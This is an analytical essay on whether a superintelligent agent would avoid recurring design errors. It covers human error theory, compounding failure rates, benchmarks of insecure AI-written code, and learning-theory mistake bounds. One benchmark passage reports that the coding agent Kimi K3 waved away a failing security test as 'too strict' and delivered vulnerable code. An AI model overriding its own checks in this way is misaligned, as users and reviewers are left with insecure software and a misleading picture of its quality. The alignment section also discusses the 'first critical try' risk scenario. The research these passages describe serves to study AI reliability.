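# Would a more intelligent agent get recurring design problems right the first time, and is "practically perfect" performance attainable?

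## What the question asks

Design errors are mistakes people make when planning a product, before anyone uses it. Many of them recur among engineers who have never met, often years after someone published the remedy. Writers on artificial intelligence (AI) disagree about whether an agent far more intelligent than any person would still repeat such errors. Some expect it to solve familiar problems correctly the first time and to make almost no errors where errors matter. Others expect mistakes at every level of intelligence, because learning requires failure and there is always a harder problem. The dispute draws on the psychology of human error, reliability engineering, the theory of computation and tests of present AI systems.

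Suppose an engineer has a week to build a login system for a small online shop. She scrambles the stored passwords with a fast function, so a thief who copies the database can try an enormous number of guesses. She also sets no limit on failed logins, and her password-reset links never expire. These are all old problems, and a specialist would know how to fix each one. Now suppose the shop gives the same job to an agent that has read every published account of a broken login system, remembers them all, and can reread its own code a thousand times before handing it over.

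One might predict that the agent errs less often than the engineer. If each built a hundred login systems, fewer of the agent's would have security holes. A stronger prediction is that the agent avoids whole classes of error. For example, its password reset links would always expire, even if it made other mistakes. The strongest prediction is that it makes practically no errors. Practically perfect performance means an error rate so low that nobody should expect a serious error over the whole period of use. Because the standard covers all use over that period, an error rate low enough for a shop open for two years could be far too high for a national bank.

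Evidence for one of these predictions need not support the others. An agent could halve its error rate and still make every kind of error the engineer makes, or it could stop making those kinds of error and start making others. Bruce Schneier and Nathan Sanders, in an article that the programmer Simon Willison (2025) excerpted on his blog, imagine a company that wants an AI model's help with a business problem. Even after seeing that the model understands what makes a product profitable, the company must also "be sure it won't forget what money is", which nobody would think to check with a human consultant.

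### Slips, mistakes and first attempts

In *The Nature and Varieties of Human Error*, a chapter of his book *The Human Contribution*, the psychologist James Reason classifies errors by whether the person's actions went as planned. If they did not, the error is a slip, or a lapse if memory failed. If they did but still missed the goal, the plan was at fault and the error is a mistake. A physician who means to prescribe 0.5 milligrams and writes 5 has made a slip. Reason's formal definition of 1990, which the University of New Mexico's *Patient Safety and Quality Improvement* course reproduces, counts a failure of execution as a slip whether or not the plan was good. A narrower definition is more useful for comparing agents. Under it, a slip is an error in carrying out a correct plan, and a mistake is an error in the plan itself, caused by a wrong belief, a missing fact or a wrong aim. An engineer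 makes a slip when she types the wrong variable name, and a mistake when she wrongly decides that a fast scrambling function will do.

Mistakes are harder to find than slips. The Flight Safety Foundation quotes Reason's warning that mistakes can pass unnoticed for long periods and remain a matter of debate even after someone detects them. Rereading the code against the plan may expose the wrong variable name, but it won't expose a mistaken choice of scrambling function, because the code matches the plan. Slips can be just as serious, though. Reason identifies an operator's wrong movement of a control at Chernobyl as an everyday slip that could not have destroyed the reactor by itself but was a necessary part of the chain of events that did.

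Reason also rejects the idea that errors occur at random. He describes "recurrent error traps", situations in which different people keep making the same error. British studies of trains that passed red signals traced a very large share of the cases to a small number of signals, which suggested that poor siting and visibility mattered more than careless drivers. Recurring design problems also come up in similar form each time, so a designer could in principle know a good solution beforehand, just as a railway can move a badly placed signal once and help every later driver.

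A design succeeds at the first attempt if it works when people first use it for real, with no earlier failure of that design to learn from. The designer may still rehearse, run simulations and study other people's failures. The shop's login system would be a new design for a familiar problem, so it could succeed at the first attempt even after thousands of other login systems had failed. Succeeding at the first attempt on a problem that nobody has met before is much harder.

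### Where the errors come from

An agent that has cured itself of forgetfulness may still lack a fact, and an agent with all the facts may still have received the wrong instructions. Seven sources of error need separate treatment:

| Source of error | How it might spoil the login system |
|---|---|
| A known solution not applied | The engineer knows that failed logins need a limit and, short of time, leaves it out |
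| A missing fact | A supplier has changed how its software checks dates and has told nobody |
| Random variation | She would write the expiry check correctly nine times in ten, and this is the tenth |
| A wrong specification | The shop asks for logins that last a month and forgets that its customers share computers |
| A problem too hard to compute | Nobody can work through every sequence of requests the system might receive |
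| Chance | A hardware fault alters a stored value on the night of the launch |
| An opponent | An attacker studies the finished system for the case its designer left out |

A specification states what a design is supposed to do, and people judge the design's correctness against it. If the specification is wrong, a design can still meet it, as the month-long login does exactly what the shop asked for. Random variation is the difference in an agent's work from one attempt to the next, as distinct from chance, which lies in the world. Reason's 1990 definition of error excludes failures due to chance, but a designer is still responsible for some of them, since a good design allows for faulty hardware.

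The division into slips and mistakes does not match the table's categories. Reason describes a physician who uses the wrong formula to adjust an antibiotic dose for a patient with kidney disease, and a junior doctor who makes no adjustment because he does not know that kidney disease calls for one. Both have made mistakes that put the patient in the same danger, but the physician failed to apply a solution within reach, while the junior doctor was missing a fact. A better memory for known solutions would help with the login limit but not with a change that the supplier never announced.

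### The two expectations

Geoffrey Irving, a computer scientist who was later chief scientist of the UK's AI Security Institute, set out the optimistic view in *Increasingly bizarre typos?*, an undated blog essay from 2015 or later (it mentions Google's Deep Dream). He starts from his own habit of dropping or swapping whole words, and observes that people err at every scale, from misspellings to programs built on false assumptions and political views they hold for decades. He expects an AI that designs itself to be "essentially immune to bad errors", because it could correct its own errors until almost none remained. He expects this even though he thinks future AIs will make looser and more numerous associations between ideas than people do, which might seem likely to produce stranger errors. However, "error" is a fuzzy notion outside formal settings, and the AI would be free of error only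 "whenever it desired". For Irving, that means on important decisions, since a little error helps in exploring ideas.

The user juggins took the opposite view in *Superintelligent AI will make mistakes*, posted on the forum LessWrong in January 2025. juggins expects regular and consequential mistakes, because an agent learns a new skill partly by failing at it, and moves on to a harder problem once it has mastered one. Some readers found this reassuring, but juggins replied that fallibility makes such an AI more dangerous, because in addition to defeating people deliberately, it could kill them by accident while attempting some very advanced physics, through an error that no human would recognise. One commenter answered that mistakes would "almost completely disappear" above some level of extreme superintelligence, and another asked whether the error in Andrew Wiles's first proof of Fermat's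 Last Theorem had helped chimpanzees.

As the Wiles remark shows, much of the disagreement is about which errors count. Irving allows for stray errors in exploratory thought, and juggins concedes that tasks now beyond an AI will not stay in its "stretch zone" for long. They still disagree about important decisions of a new kind, where the agent has every reason to be careful but no experience to draw on. Irving's essay relies on errors being easier to recognise than thoughts are to have, which he says is often true, but he has since described a case where it isn't. In a 2026 interview with 80,000 Hours, which produces a podcast on AI and other global problems, he described experiments in which people debated physics questions and one side won with a long, false argument whose flaw neither debater could locate. He said superintelligent models could get stuck in the same way because "they're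 not magic".

### How small error rates compound

Suppose a design takes N decisions, each fails with probability p, and the failures are independent. The chance that all of them succeed is

$$(1-p)^N$$

With 1,000 decisions, 99.9% reliability on each gives about a 37% chance that the whole design is sound, and 99.99% gives about 90%. For small p the formula is close to $e^{-pN}$, so the chance depends on the product pN, the expected number of errors. A designer who wants 99% confidence in all thousand decisions can fail on only about one decision in 100,000. An agent can therefore err far less often than any engineer and still be a long way from practically perfect.

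The formula assumes that failures are independent. If they aren't, the same p can produce very different outcomes. The chance of at least one failure ranges from p, when all the decisions fail together or not at all, to Np, when no two failures ever occur in the same design. With a thousand decisions at 99.9% each, the share of designs in which every decision succeeds could therefore be anywhere from zero to 99.9%.

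An agent's chance of finishing a long task also depends on whether it can recover from errors. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026), a paper on agents built from large language models (LLMs), calculates that if an agent gets each step right 99% of the time, its chance of a flawless run drops below one half at 69 steps. The paper treats this only as a baseline, because an agent that notices an error can still finish the job. In the paper's simple model, a run picks up errors at some rate and then either repairs them or breaks down, and survival over a long run depends mainly on the rate of repair. Current agents are poor at repair. In an analysis of 2,518 recorded runs that the paper cites, agents seldom noticed their errors, and in many cases one early error made the run fail.

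Measured success on long tasks follows the formula only loosely. *Beyond pass@1* (2026) tested ten models on tasks of four lengths, and average success fell from 76.3% on short tasks to 50.5% on long ones, then rose slightly to 52.1% on the longest. Qwen3 30B scored 75.8% on short tasks, which implies about 33% on tasks four times as long, but it scored only 22.2% on those. The paper attributes the shortfall to correlated errors, since an agent with a wrong idea tends to stick to it. But if the error rate per step stays fixed, correlated errors fall in fewer runs and leave more runs free of errors, so success should be higher than the formula predicts. The shortfall suggests instead that the steps of long tasks are harder. The paper also found that GLM-4.5 Air stopped before completing even the first subtask in 1% of short episodes and 25% of very long ones, which supports the same conclusion.

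Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, found that a constant chance of failure for each minute a human would need could explain agents' results on one suite of research-engineering tasks. This is the compounding formula in continuous form, and it gives each agent a half-life, the task length at which it succeeds half the time. An agent with a half-life of one hour would reach 99% only on tasks of less than a minute. *Within-task hazards of AI agents* (2026) quotes Ord's later conclusion that the failure rate probably declines as a task goes on, but argues that success curves of this kind cannot show whether it does. If some tasks are harder than others, agents tend to fail the harder ones early, so the average failure rate over the remaining tasks appears to fall even when it is constant within every task.

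Compounding favours the agent when only one attempt has to succeed. With k independent attempts, each succeeding with probability s, the chance of at least one success is $1-(1-s)^k$, so a hundred attempts at 5% each give at least one success 99.4% of the time. A commenter on the juggins post described such cases as problems that would yield to a thousand years of thought followed by a hundred simultaneous "first tries". Both calculations apply to login systems, because the designer has to get every decision right while an attacker needs only one hole.

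### Why alignment theorists ask

Alignment theorists study how to make AI systems pursue the goals people intend. They have reason to care about very small error rates, because capable systems may design their own successors. Irving told 80,000 Hours that the leading AI companies already plan to have models supervise their own training as the models grow stronger. If every redesign carried an independent one-in-a-billion chance of corrupting the system's goals, those goals would have about a 37% chance of surviving a billion redesigns. Some theorists have therefore looked for ways to redesign a system without adding new risk at each step.

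Some designs also allow no second attempt. In a list of dangers on the website of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), Eliezer Yudkowsky argues that people must get alignment right on the "first critical try" at a dangerous level of intelligence, because a failure there would kill everyone and leave nobody to learn from it. Weaker systems can provide information beforehand, but he expects many of the problems to stay hidden until a system is strong enough to be dangerous. If an AI designs that system, the AI must get alignment right on the first critical try.

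Yudkowsky thinks the problem can be solved. He guesses that people could build an aligned superintelligence in six months if they had a textbook from a hundred years in the future containing all the simple ideas that work in practice. He compares this to neural networks, most of which used the sigmoid, a complicated and fragile function, for decades until researchers discovered and popularised a better one that amounts to max(x, 0). With the textbook, aligning a superintelligence would mean applying known solutions, and researchers can measure how reliably people and machines do that.

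## Applying known solutions to recurring problems

If the solution to a problem has already been published, an agent that gets the problem wrong has failed to recall the solution, to recognise that the problem calls for it, or to carry it out. The engineer building the shop's login system might not remember that password-reset links should expire. She might remember this but not apply it, because she thinks of the link as part of an email and not as giving temporary access to an account. Or she might write the expiry check and compare the two dates the wrong way round.

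A better memory should help most with recalling known solutions. When an experienced engineer retires, her replacement has to learn about reset links from scratch, whereas every copy of an AI model starts with whatever the original knew. But published code contains old flaws as well as remedies, so an agent with a better memory also remembers more bad examples. In *Last Secure Code Benchmark* (Wu, Ge and colleagues, 2026), security experts audited 120 failed attempts by AI coding agents and found that Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, the two leading models in the tests, often reproduced an open-source project's original code from memory, including the security hole.

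Broad knowledge should help an agent recognize recurring problems, which rarely look exactly the same twice. An agent that has seen a thousand insecure reset links is more likely to notice the next one, and a patient agent could check a design against a list of every known flaw. But recognition relies on treating similar things as alike, and sometimes they differ in a way that matters. Irving argues in *Increasingly bizarre typos?* that this blurring of related ideas is one of the keys to intelligence and will therefore never go away.

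Attention should help an agent apply a known solution correctly. An agent that never tires can reread and test its code until it finds mistakes such as reversed dates. Attention helps less when the published solution is vague. For example, "Check everything the user types" is good advice, but it doesn't specify what to check for.

Suppose an agent recalls the right solution 95% of the time, recognises that it applies in 40% of those cases, and carries it out correctly in 90% of the cases where it recognises this. It will get about 34% of problems right. A perfect memory would raise that only to 36%, but perfect recognition would raise it to about 86%. An optimist can reply that a much more intelligent agent would improve at all three steps. None of these steps requires discovering anything new, so the agent has no obvious need to fail before it succeeds.

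### Security flaws in AI-written code

Software security is a good test of the optimist's case, because the main types of flaw are old and well documented. The MITRE Corporation catalogues them publicly in the Common Weakness Enumeration. In SQL injection, for example, a program inserts a user's text directly into a database command, so an attacker can enter text that the database runs as part of the command. The remedy is to send the command and the user's text to the database separately.

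Veracode's *GenAI Code Security Report* (2026) describes the latest in a series of tests covering more than 100 models. Each model received 80 functions with part of the code missing and a comment describing what the missing part should do. The tasks covered four types of flaw in four programming languages, with five tasks for each combination. A model could complete each function securely or insecurely, but the instructions did not mention security. Veracode then scanned the completed code for flaws with its own software, without running the code.

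The eleven new models in Veracode's 2026 report wrote secure code on 56% of tasks on average, compared with 55% in the first report. Six of the eleven scored between 50% and 53%. The top score fell from 72% for GPT-5 Mini in the previous year's test to 68% for GPT-5.5, so the average does not conceal gains by the best models. Veracode sells security testing, so it has a commercial interest in low scores.

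Scores differed far more by type of flaw than by model. Across the whole series, models avoided weak encryption 87% of the time and SQL injection 83% of the time. They avoided cross-site scripting, in which text from one user runs as code in another user's browser, only 15% of the time, and log injection, in which an attacker forges log entries by adding line breaks, only 12% of the time. Veracode explains that separating a command from its data is always the safer choice, so a model can learn it as a habit. To prevent cross-site scripting and log injection, a model has to know where text came from, and a single function may not show that. Veracode concludes that more training data will not solve the problem.

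Other evidence suggests that this is too pessimistic. *Newer and Bigger, but Safer?* (Santos de Moura, Matuschek et al., 2026) tested 32 models from seven families by running their code and attacking it. In every family, the newest models wrote working, secure code more often than the oldest. OpenAI's newest flagship no longer produced any cross-site scripting flaws in working code, so language models can avoid that flaw. But on the tasks that tested for log injection, nearly all of most models' working code was still vulnerable. In a single attempt, the newest flagships still wrote working code that failed the security test on 13% (GPT-5.6 Sol) to 28% (Gemini 3.1 Pro) of tasks.

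Some newer models also introduced flaws that older ones had avoided. When a task involved searching a text, earlier models searched for the user's exact words. The newest flagship models from Google, OpenAI and DeepSeek treated the words as a pattern to interpret. This kind of search is more powerful, but it has a known problem, which is that an attacker can submit a pattern that ties up the computer.

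### Larger projects and the comparison with people

*Is Vibe Coding Safe?* (Zhao, Wang and colleagues, 2025) presents SusVibes, a benchmark that tests AI agents on whole software projects. Its 186 features come from real open-source projects, where human programmers had first written each one insecurely and later repaired it. The researchers removed each feature, asked an agent, without mentioning security, to write it again, and tested separately whether the new code worked and whether it was secure.

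In each of BaxBench's 392 tasks (Vero et al., 2025), a model writes the server side of a web application, and the benchmark's software then attacks it. *Beyond Passing Tests* (Kadam, 2026), a review of 628 studies, reports that the attacks succeeded against around half of each model's correct programs. *SoK* (Patir, Guo et al., 2026) later tested GPT-5.1-Codex-Mini, a small coding model, on BaxBench and on CWEval, the set of short functions that Santos de Moura and colleagues also used.

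Wu and colleagues tested newer models on tasks made from 150 real vulnerabilities. Each vulnerability gave three tasks, in which an agent had to write a function, a file or a larger part of the project. The table shows the best result from each of these tests.

| Test | Best system tested | Code works | Code works and is secure |
|---|---|---|---|
| SusVibes (Zhao and colleagues) | Claude 4 Sonnet | 57% | 11.8% |
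| Last Secure Code Benchmark (Wu and colleagues) | Claude Fable 5 | about 90% | 25.1% |
| BaxBench (Patir and colleagues) | GPT-5.1-Codex-Mini with programming tools | 58.2% | 41.8% |
| CWEval (Patir and colleagues) | GPT-5.1-Codex-Mini with programming tools | 96.6% | 91.6% |

The much older and smaller model has the higher security scores because the tasks differ. Zhao and colleagues used only features that people had got wrong, and Wu and colleagues also favoured complicated repairs in large projects. The original programmers would have scored zero on both tests. Low scores therefore show that AI agents fall into many of the recurrent error traps that caught people, but not that they do so more often than people.

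The CWEval result is the best evidence for the optimistic view. Without tools, GPT-5.1-Codex-Mini wrote working, secure code on 60.5% of the tasks. When Patir and colleagues gave it access to files, a command line and a development environment, the figure rose to 91.6%. The tools helped the model use security knowledge it already had. On BaxBench, the same change raised the figure only from 34.2% to 41.8%.

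Greater ability helps on harder tasks, but slowly. Kadam tested thirteen current models and found that more capable models write more secure code. But the leading agents still wrote working but insecure code on about 40% of SusVibes tasks, compared with 45% for Claude 4 Sonnet in 2025.

Wu and colleagues also found that success depended on how a problem was presented. Claude Fable 5 was the most consistent, but it wrote working, secure code in all three versions of a task for only about 12% of the vulnerabilities. Agents did no worse on security when they had to write more of the project, and some did better. Wu and colleagues suggest that an agent filling a gap in existing code follows the surrounding structure and so recreates the original flaw. An agent that fully understood the flaw would avoid it in every version.

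*What is the Difference Between Me and You?* (Improta, Liguori and Cotroneo, 2026) compared nearly 800,000 human-written functions in Python, Java and C with versions that three AI assistants wrote from the functions' descriptions. Software that scans for flaws found more security problems, and more severe ones, in the AI code in Python and Java, but fewer severe memory errors in the AI code in C. The comparison is not quite even, because much of the human code came from mature projects, while the assistants had only a description. The assistants were also older models. The researchers later gave Claude Opus 4.8 a set of 600 tasks chosen because they often lead to flaws, and the scan found security problems in about a third of its answers.

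Different models also tend to make the same errors. Kahn and Hastings (2026), in *Security Vulnerability Patterns in AI-Generated Code*, asked ChatGPT, Microsoft Copilot and Google Gemini to write the same three office scripts. Of the 17 types of flaw found, nine appeared in code from all three. The study covered only nine scripts, and its flaw counts mean little because the researchers asked an AI reviewer for at most five flaws per script and it listed five every time. Still, the overlap is consistent with log injection, where models from competing companies fail in the same way.

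### Knowing the defence and leaving it out

Few of these failures occur because the model cannot recall the rule. Patir and colleagues turned 456 published rules for secure programming into 6,382 questions with fixed answers. The questions covered what each rule requires, why breaking it is dangerous, how to apply it and when it is relevant. The four models tested could clearly recall most of the rules, with average scores of 86% to 97% on the different sets of rules, even though three of them were small (Qwen2.5-14B and two versions of it with extra security training). Yet Qwen2.5-14B wrote working, secure code on only 41.2% of CWEval tasks and 3.8% of BaxBench tasks. The difference in scores exaggerates the gap between recalling the rules and applying them, because answering a question is easier than writing a program and most of the BaxBench programs did not work at all.

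In one task, a security-trained version of Qwen2.5 put a user's text straight into a web page. The model could explain why a program should neutralise such text first, so the researchers concluded that it had failed to recognise that the rule applied. In another task, an attacker could add line breaks to a server's message to a browser and so control the rest of the message. The model checked the user's text, but only for invalid characters, and line breaks are valid. It had recognised the problem but carried out the solution badly.

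Stronger models make similar errors. For Checkmarx's *Capability Without Security*, Ilya Kabanov of The Weather Report, a research organisation, ran SusVibes and an older benchmark on Claude Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5 and two Gemini models. Checkmarx sells application security and paid for the study, but says The Weather Report kept full control of the tests and conclusions. The models wrote working code on 83% to 95% of tasks, but according to Checkmarx only 24% to 36% of that code was secure. In an article on the study, *AI coding models make working code, not secure code*, Lagonsin (2026) gives the same 24% to 36% as a share of all answers. He also reports that two-thirds to three-quarters of the working code was insecure, which fits Checkmarx's version better.

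In several cases that Kabanov checked by hand, a model named the exact defence in its planning notes and then wrote code without it. An agent should be able to catch such slips by comparing its code with its notes. *Broken by Default* (2026) reports that five older models found 70 of 89 flaws when they reviewed their own code, although this figure does not count false alarms.

An agent can also notice a problem and dismiss it. Wu and colleagues report that Kimi K3's own tests sometimes revealed a security problem, which the model dismissed by deciding that "the test is too strict". In another task, Kimi K3 had to read settings from files that users upload. It wrote 33 checks of its own, and its code passed all 14 of the researchers' tests of whether it worked. But the code failed all four security tests because Kimi K3 had chosen a file reader that runs instructions hidden in the file. Claude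 Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol chose the safe version of the same reader.

People also find it easier to recognise errors in general than in themselves. In *Cognitive Sophistication Does Not Attenuate the Bias Blind Spot*, West, Meserve and Stanovich (2012) described well-known errors of thinking to participants, such as judging a decision by its outcome, and asked them how prone they and other people were to each one. Participants tended to rate themselves as less prone than others, which psychologists call the bias blind spot. The blind spot was no smaller in more intelligent participants, and if anything it was larger. Participants without a blind spot were no better at avoiding the errors.

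The study measured what people believe about their errors, not how often they apply a known remedy. The range of human intelligence is also narrow compared with the gap between a person and a superintelligent agent. Still, the result counts against assuming that greater intelligence alone will make an agent better at recognising its own errors.

### Lack of ability or lack of instruction

Models may write insecure code because they are not intelligent enough to see what security requires, or because nobody asked for secure code, in training or in the instructions. If the second explanation is right, the failures are weak evidence of what a more intelligent agent would do when it was trying to write secure code. Irving's prediction covered only the errors that an AI wanted to avoid.

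Training could explain many of the security flaws in code written by models. According to Veracode's *Spring 2026 GenAI Code Security Update* (2026), secure and insecure code often produce the same output for typical inputs. Training a model to pass ordinary tests therefore does little to favor the secure version. Public code also contains many old flaws that the model can copy. If this is right, a larger model with the same kind of training should not write more secure code, and Veracode did find almost no effect of size. Models with more than 100 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers inside a model, averaged 53%, and those with fewer than 20 billion averaged 51%.

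To test the effect of instructions, Wu and colleagues added one sentence to every task, asking for code that works and is free of plausible vulnerabilities. GPT-5.6 Sol's share of working, secure solutions rose from 24.7% to 46.2%. Two other models gained about 16 points each, and DeepSeek V4 Pro gained only one. GPT-5.6 Sol's share of working but insecure solutions fell from 64% to 41%, so the model was evidently already able to avoid about a third of those flaws.

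Other studies found smaller effects. Reminders added four points on average in *Broken by Default*, and between one and eight on Kabanov's SusVibes tasks. Zhao and colleagues told agents which type of flaw to avoid, which should have made the flaw much easier to recognize. Zhao's slides about the work report that security improved by only about three points, while the share of working solutions fell by as much as seven. The agents in these studies used older models than GPT-5.6 Sol, but Kabanov's models were not far behind it, so the wording of the reminder and the choice of tasks probably matter too.

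More thinking does not close the gap by itself. When Kabanov told models to reason harder, security did not improve and the number of working solutions halved. Making the model list possible attacks before writing code raised the share of working, secure solutions to between 43% and 49%. The list prompts the model to look for problems it might otherwise not recognise. A security review afterwards raised the share to between 47% and 56%, but the two extra steps together made the work four to five times as expensive.

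Training for security can also help. *SecureVibe* (2026) reports that models with such training improved on both SusVibes and BaxBench without becoming worse at general programming. On SusVibes, the gap between working code and secure code was smaller for SecureVibe than for the more powerful GPT-5.6 Sol. That comparison somewhat favors weaker models, because a model that writes less working code has less of it that could be insecure. The improvement on both benchmarks is better evidence that the models learned something general.

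Soltanian Fard Jahromi, Tahir and colleagues (2026), in *On Fixing Insecure AI-Generated Code through Model Fine-Tuning and Prompting Strategies*, compared extra training with three ways of wording the instructions, using five models including GPT-5. Extra training worked best. Every method could eliminate SQL injection, but none eliminated all flaws across all the models. Missing limits on repeated requests, like the shop's unlimited failed logins, were among the hardest to fix. Some repairs also introduced new flaws, often in code the model had added to check users' input. Security training can also leave a model producing less code that is both working and secure. Patir and colleagues found that one security-trained version of Qwen2.5 wrote such code on 30.3% of CWEval tasks, down from 41.2% for the original, because much more of its code failed to work.

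Some failures remain even when models know that security matters. Wu and colleagues found that agents did best on memory errors, which a careful programmer can prevent by checking the code. They did worst where security depended on an unstated policy, such as which data to withhold from a user. Across the six models, only 0.7% of attempts at tasks about exposed information were both working and secure, and the reminder barely helped. Part of the problem was missing information, since the agents had no way to ask what the policy was. But a sensible engineer would guess that the shop's customers should not see each other's addresses. An agent can only make that guess by imagining how strangers will use the finished program, and these results are the strongest support for the view that current models lack the ability to do so. Wu and colleagues suspect that training causes even these failures,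 because developers reward agents for passing tests and not for anticipating attacks.

Engineers can also build a known solution into their tools, so that nobody has to recall it. Santos de Moura and colleagues studied programs that check digital signatures, where a common flaw is letting the sender choose the method of checking. The flaw appeared in 73% of the working programs in Go and 71% of those in C, but in only 4% of those in Python, although the same 32 models wrote all of them. Python's rate was lower because its library requires the programmer to name the method before it checks a signature. Memory-safe languages similarly make many memory errors impossible to write in ordinary code.

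## Getting a new kind of problem right without trial and error

An agent can learn by reading that password-reset links should expire, because other people once ran shops whose links never expired. Nobody has yet failed at a new kind of problem, so there is no remedy to read about. This is the kind of problem juggins has in mind when arguing that an agent learns partly by failing and then moves on to something harder. Greater intelligence would shorten each round of learning, but every round would still include failures.

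The argument does not establish how many failures to expect or why they must happen where they matter. Learning theory can at least provide the expected number of failures.

### How many mistakes learning takes

Littlestone (1988), in *Learning Quickly When Irrelevant Attributes Abound*, studied a learner that answers a series of yes-or-no questions and hears after each one whether it was right. One fixed rule determines the correct answers, and the learner has a list of candidate rules that it knows includes the right one. There are no practice questions, so every wrong answer counts. Littlestone scores the learner by the most mistakes it could make, whatever the questions and whichever candidate is right.

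Suppose an agent has to say, for one joint after another in a new alloy, whether the joint will hold. Everything it knows about the alloy is consistent with 1,024 different rules. Littlestone's halving algorithm tells it to let each rule vote, give the majority's answer, and then delete every rule that voted wrongly. If the agent's answer was wrong, at least half the rules voted for it, so each mistake cuts the list at least in half. One mistake leaves at most 512 rules and two leave at most 256. After ten mistakes only the right rule remains, and the agent never errs again. For a list C of any finite size, the number of mistakes M satisfies

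$$M \le \log_2 |C|$$

This supports the optimistic view, because the bound grows very slowly. With a list of a million rules, the agent makes at most 19 mistakes, and with a billion, at most 29. The agent also learns from its correct answers, since it can then delete any rules that voted the other way.

The actual number of mistakes can be much lower than the formula's upper limit. In one of Littlestone's examples, exactly one of many settings is faulty, and the learner must say whether each one is faulty. With 1,024 settings there are 1,024 candidate rules, but the learner can answer "no" every time until it is wrong. It then knows the whole rule, so it makes at most one mistake.

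The number of mistakes a learner can be forced to make depends on how the candidates disagree, which the Littlestone dimension measures. Consider a tree with a question at each fork, where candidates that answer "yes" go down one branch and those that answer "no" go down the other. The Littlestone dimension is the greatest depth d at which such a tree can be complete, meaning that each possible sequence of d answers fits at least one candidate. An opponent can walk down this tree, ask the question at each fork, and declare the learner wrong whatever it says. After d questions the learner has made d mistakes, and some candidate still fits everything the opponent has told it. Littlestone also describes an algorithm that never makes more than d mistakes, so d is the lowest worst-case number of mistakes that any deterministic learner can achieve.

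The faulty setting has dimension one. If the 1,024 rules about the alloy are instead all combinations of answers to ten unrelated questions, the dimension is ten. Littlestone's minimum applies to every algorithm, no matter how much computation it uses, so an agent that thinks for a thousand years before each answer still makes ten mistakes in the worst case. This is the most exact version of juggins's claim.

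Tossing coins helps a little, because an opponent cannot know in advance how a coin will land. *Optimal Prediction Using Expert Advice and Randomized Littlestone Dimension* (Filmus, Hanneke and colleagues, 2023) works out the lowest expected number of mistakes for learners that use chance, which is at least half the Littlestone dimension. For the ten unrelated questions, it is five. Even without an opponent, if all 1,024 combinations are equally likely, any agent should expect five mistakes and has a one in 1,024 chance of making none.

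First-attempt success therefore depends on what the agent's prior knowledge has ruled out. If earlier work on similar alloys has settled eight of the ten questions, the agent will make at most two mistakes and has a one in four chance of making none. If it has settled all ten, the problem is no longer new in any important sense. The agent can also succeed without knowing which rule is right if it can find a design that works under every remaining rule.

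Unlike Littlestone's learner, designers can choose which questions they face. Plaut, Zhu and Russell (2024), in *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help*, mention that learning an unknown threshold on a continuous scale, a very simple problem, has infinite Littlestone dimension. If a joint breaks above some unknown load, an opponent can force mistakes forever by asking about loads closer and closer to the breaking point. An engineer can avoid all of these mistakes by making the joint twice as thick as it probably needs to be. But a thicker joint is heavier, and the more a design has to achieve, the less room there is for such margins.

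An agent could also decline to answer. *The Extended Littlestone's Dimension for Learning with Mistakes and Abstentions* (2016) covers learners that may say "don't know" and counts their abstentions together with their mistakes. An agent that answers only when all the surviving rules agree never makes a mistake, as long as the right rule is on its list. For the ten unrelated questions, it abstains ten times. For the single faulty setting, it could abstain 1,023 times to avoid one mistake, because each revealed answer might eliminate only one candidate.

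### Learners that consider every rule

Littlestone's guarantee fails if the right rule is missing from the list. In the 1960s and 1970s, the mathematician Ray Solomonoff developed an ideal predictor whose list contains every process that a computer program could generate. It gives more weight to processes with short programs, halving the weight for each extra bit of program length. *A Philosophical Treatise of Universal Induction* (2011) gives his main result, which in a slightly expanded notation is

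$$\sum_{t=1}^{\infty}\mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_{x_t}\big(M(x_t\mid x_{<t})-\mu(x_t\mid x_{<t})\big)^2\Big] < K(\mu)\ln 2 + O(1)$$

Here μ is the true process, and the two terms in the inner brackets are the probabilities that the predictor M and μ assign to the next symbol, given everything so far. K(μ) is the length in bits of the shortest program for μ. The left side is the predictor's total expected squared error over an infinite future, and the right side is finite. If a 1,000-bit program generates the predictor's world, the total is below about 693 plus a constant. When the process involves no chance, the number of wrong predictions is of the same order as K(μ), according to *Algorithmic Complexity Bounds on Future Prediction Errors*.

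Both sides of the dispute can cite this result. The bound on errors rises with the complexity of the world, even for a mind that considers every computable possibility, but the total is finite and the errors approach zero over time.

However, no computer can run Solomonoff's predictor exactly, and approximations lose part of the guarantee. In *Approximate Solomonoff Induction*, Li and Teng (2026) measured an approximate predictor by its average shortfall η from the ideal, in bits. The extra error is on the order of η when averaged over all environments with Solomonoff's weights, but in a particular environment μ it can be on the order of η times 2 to the power K(μ), where K(μ) is the length in bits of the shortest program for μ. If the shortfall is a thousandth of a bit and the environment has a 30-bit program, the extra error could be on the order of a million.

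Li and Teng prove this by modifying an ideal predictor. They choose an opening sequence that rarely occurs and replace the predictor's next N predictions with random guesses. This barely affects its average performance, but in an environment that starts with the rare sequence, the predictor guesses at random N times in a row. They suggest that something similar helps to explain why language models score well on benchmarks but do badly in rare situations. A new kind of problem is by definition a rare situation, so an agent's average performance may be a poor guide to how well it will do on its first attempt at one.

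### When one mistake is too many

Making only a finite number of mistakes doesn't keep an agent safe if one of them is fatal. The agent also can't assume that it will make its mistakes early, while the stakes are low. Littlestone points out that the same question might come up any number of times before a different one reveals what the learner doesn't know. An agent could judge joints perfectly for twenty years because every customer ordered the same joint. The example of the faulty setting, where the agent makes only one mistake, is also a simple model of a disaster if choosing that setting destroys the factory.

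Cohen, Catt and Hutter (2020), in *Curiosity Killed or Incapacitated the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent*, studied agents that learn by acting in a world with traps, which are situations they cannot escape. An agent is asymptotically optimal if, in any computable environment, its performance approaches the best possible from wherever it has ended up. This standard is weak because an agent stuck in a trap meets it by doing as well as anyone could there. Yet Cohen and colleagues prove that any asymptotically optimal agent will be destroyed or incapacitated with probability 1, assuming that no course of action brings almost perfect rewards forever.

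The proof relies on the agent's need to explore. Suppose the agent has tried some course of action n times and never tries it again. In some computable world consistent with everything the agent has seen, the next try would have brought perfect rewards from then on. To be optimal in every computable world, the agent must therefore keep trying everything. If one of the things it tries has at least a probability ε of destroying it each time, its chance of surviving n tries is at most $(1-\varepsilon)^n$, which shrinks to zero as n grows. It can escape only if destruction moves permanently out of its reach, and an agent in the real world would have to lose most of its abilities for that to happen. One of the three researchers recalls wondering as a child whether he could fly if he jumped from high enough, but he never tested it and so never found out.

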